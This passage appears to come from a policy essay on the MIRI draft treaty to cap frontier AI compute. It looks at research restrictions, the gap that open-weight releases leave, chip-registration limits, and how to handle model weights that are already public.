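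In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expects AI to keep improving under a compute cap through better data and algorithms. The MIRI draft therefore restricts research too. It would prohibit work that greatly improves general training methods, and monitored training runs could use only techniques on an approved list. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. They would have officials interview researchers and keep track of where they work. But runs below 10²² FLOP are exempt from the approved list, and these are the easiest for an individual to do with public weights.

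The treaty's technical body could respond to better methods by lowering the limits, at first for 30 days on its own authority. But if it cut the post-training limit to 10²² FLOP, 16 chips at 40% utilization would reach it in 18 days, so the chip limit would have to fall too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* equates 100 high-end gaming cards with 33 H100s, so the present 16-chip limit is equivalent to about 48 gaming cards. A much lower chip limit would start to affect hobbyists.

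Some improvements to a model require no training. The draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models leaves out prompting, although its notes would restrict new algorithms for running models. It would be hard to ban the kind of set-up that Epoch AI built around GLM-5.3, because much of the work is ordinary software engineering. The technical body could discover that an old model had become more useful this way, but it couldn't withdraw the model if its weights were already public.

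Public weights also shorten the time a state outside the treaty would need to catch up. With 1,000 H100s at 40% utilization, a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of China's largest, takes 19 months. Adding 10²⁴ FLOP of training to a public model of that size takes 29 days. The draft treaty requires a state that withdraws to give 12 months' notice and to surrender or disable its registered clusters and chip-making equipment. Hardware is the right target because nobody can take the weights back, but enforcing this requirement depends on the departing state's cooperation or on force.

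A cap is therefore more likely to hold if the research restrictions work. Without them, public weights would become a better starting point each year for anyone who wanted to get around the cap.

### Whether states could agree to stop releases

No article in the MIRI draft expressly forbids publishing weights. This is a serious gap, because companies would still hold closed models that they had trained before the agreement with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A company could publish one of these models, making it available to every state, without breaking any numerical limit, because publishing requires no training. Another party might object under the general promise not to advance towards superintelligence, but a clear rule would be safer. In an appendix on preparatory steps, Scher and colleagues suggest only that the United States and China develop standards for open weights covering risks such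 as biological weapons.

The draft could indirectly prevent the open release of new models above 10²² FLOP. Inspectors from either country can withhold approval for a training run or require changes, so they could require the developer to promise not to publish the model before they approve the run.

A ban on releases would be easier to check than a limit on training, because publication is public. But by the time other states saw a violation, the weights would be on thousands of computers. A government could also blame a leak on thieves, and Barnett points out that covert theft makes restraint harder in the same way publication does. The ban would therefore also have to require strict security for closed weights.

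States also have reasons to keep publishing weights. Özcan and colleagues note that Mistral, France's leading AI developer, presents open-weight models as a way for France to gain AI sovereignty. They see signs of a tiered policy, in which governments encourage open weights up to a certain capability and protect the most advanced models as national security assets. The United States and China might accept a treaty like this, since each would give up releases it might not want anyway. Countries without a leading closed model would lose more, and would probably ask for guaranteed access to one in return.

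Gomes would govern hardware instead, arguing that weights are more like encryption software than centrifuges. The MIRI draft cites American export controls on encryption as a precedent for restricting research, but those controls on private use ended in 1996. The comparison with encryption software is a good reason to expect little from controls on weights that are already public. It is less persuasive for an unpublished model, which a company can still keep on its own servers.

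A workable rule might prohibit releasing any model that, after modification, would be more capable than the best one already public on a fixed date. Developers could still publish weaker models. The cutoff should be the date the rule is announced, as with China's proposed controls, so that nobody gains by rushing out a model.

### Copies already held

The chip limit would give governments some control over how people use the largest public models. The 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 would have to be registered if they are as fast as H100s, and inspectors could then visit them. Smaller models would not be covered, nor would some large ones on slower machines. For example, two Mac Studio computers can hold a compressed copy of Muse Spark Open but are far too slow to count as 16 H100s.

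Barnett thinks that containing a dangerous public model would require monitoring even the small clusters that could run it, which may be too difficult. If a developer had shared the weights with only a few organisations, the authorities might be able to stop the weights from spreading further, but they would struggle to prove that nobody had made another copy.

For weights that are already public, the more promising response is to prepare for what the models can do. Testers now have to start again whenever a better model appears. If a treaty stopped new releases above the existing level, testers could spend years finding out what people could make the current models do, and governments could use the findings to direct their spending on vaccines and software repairs.
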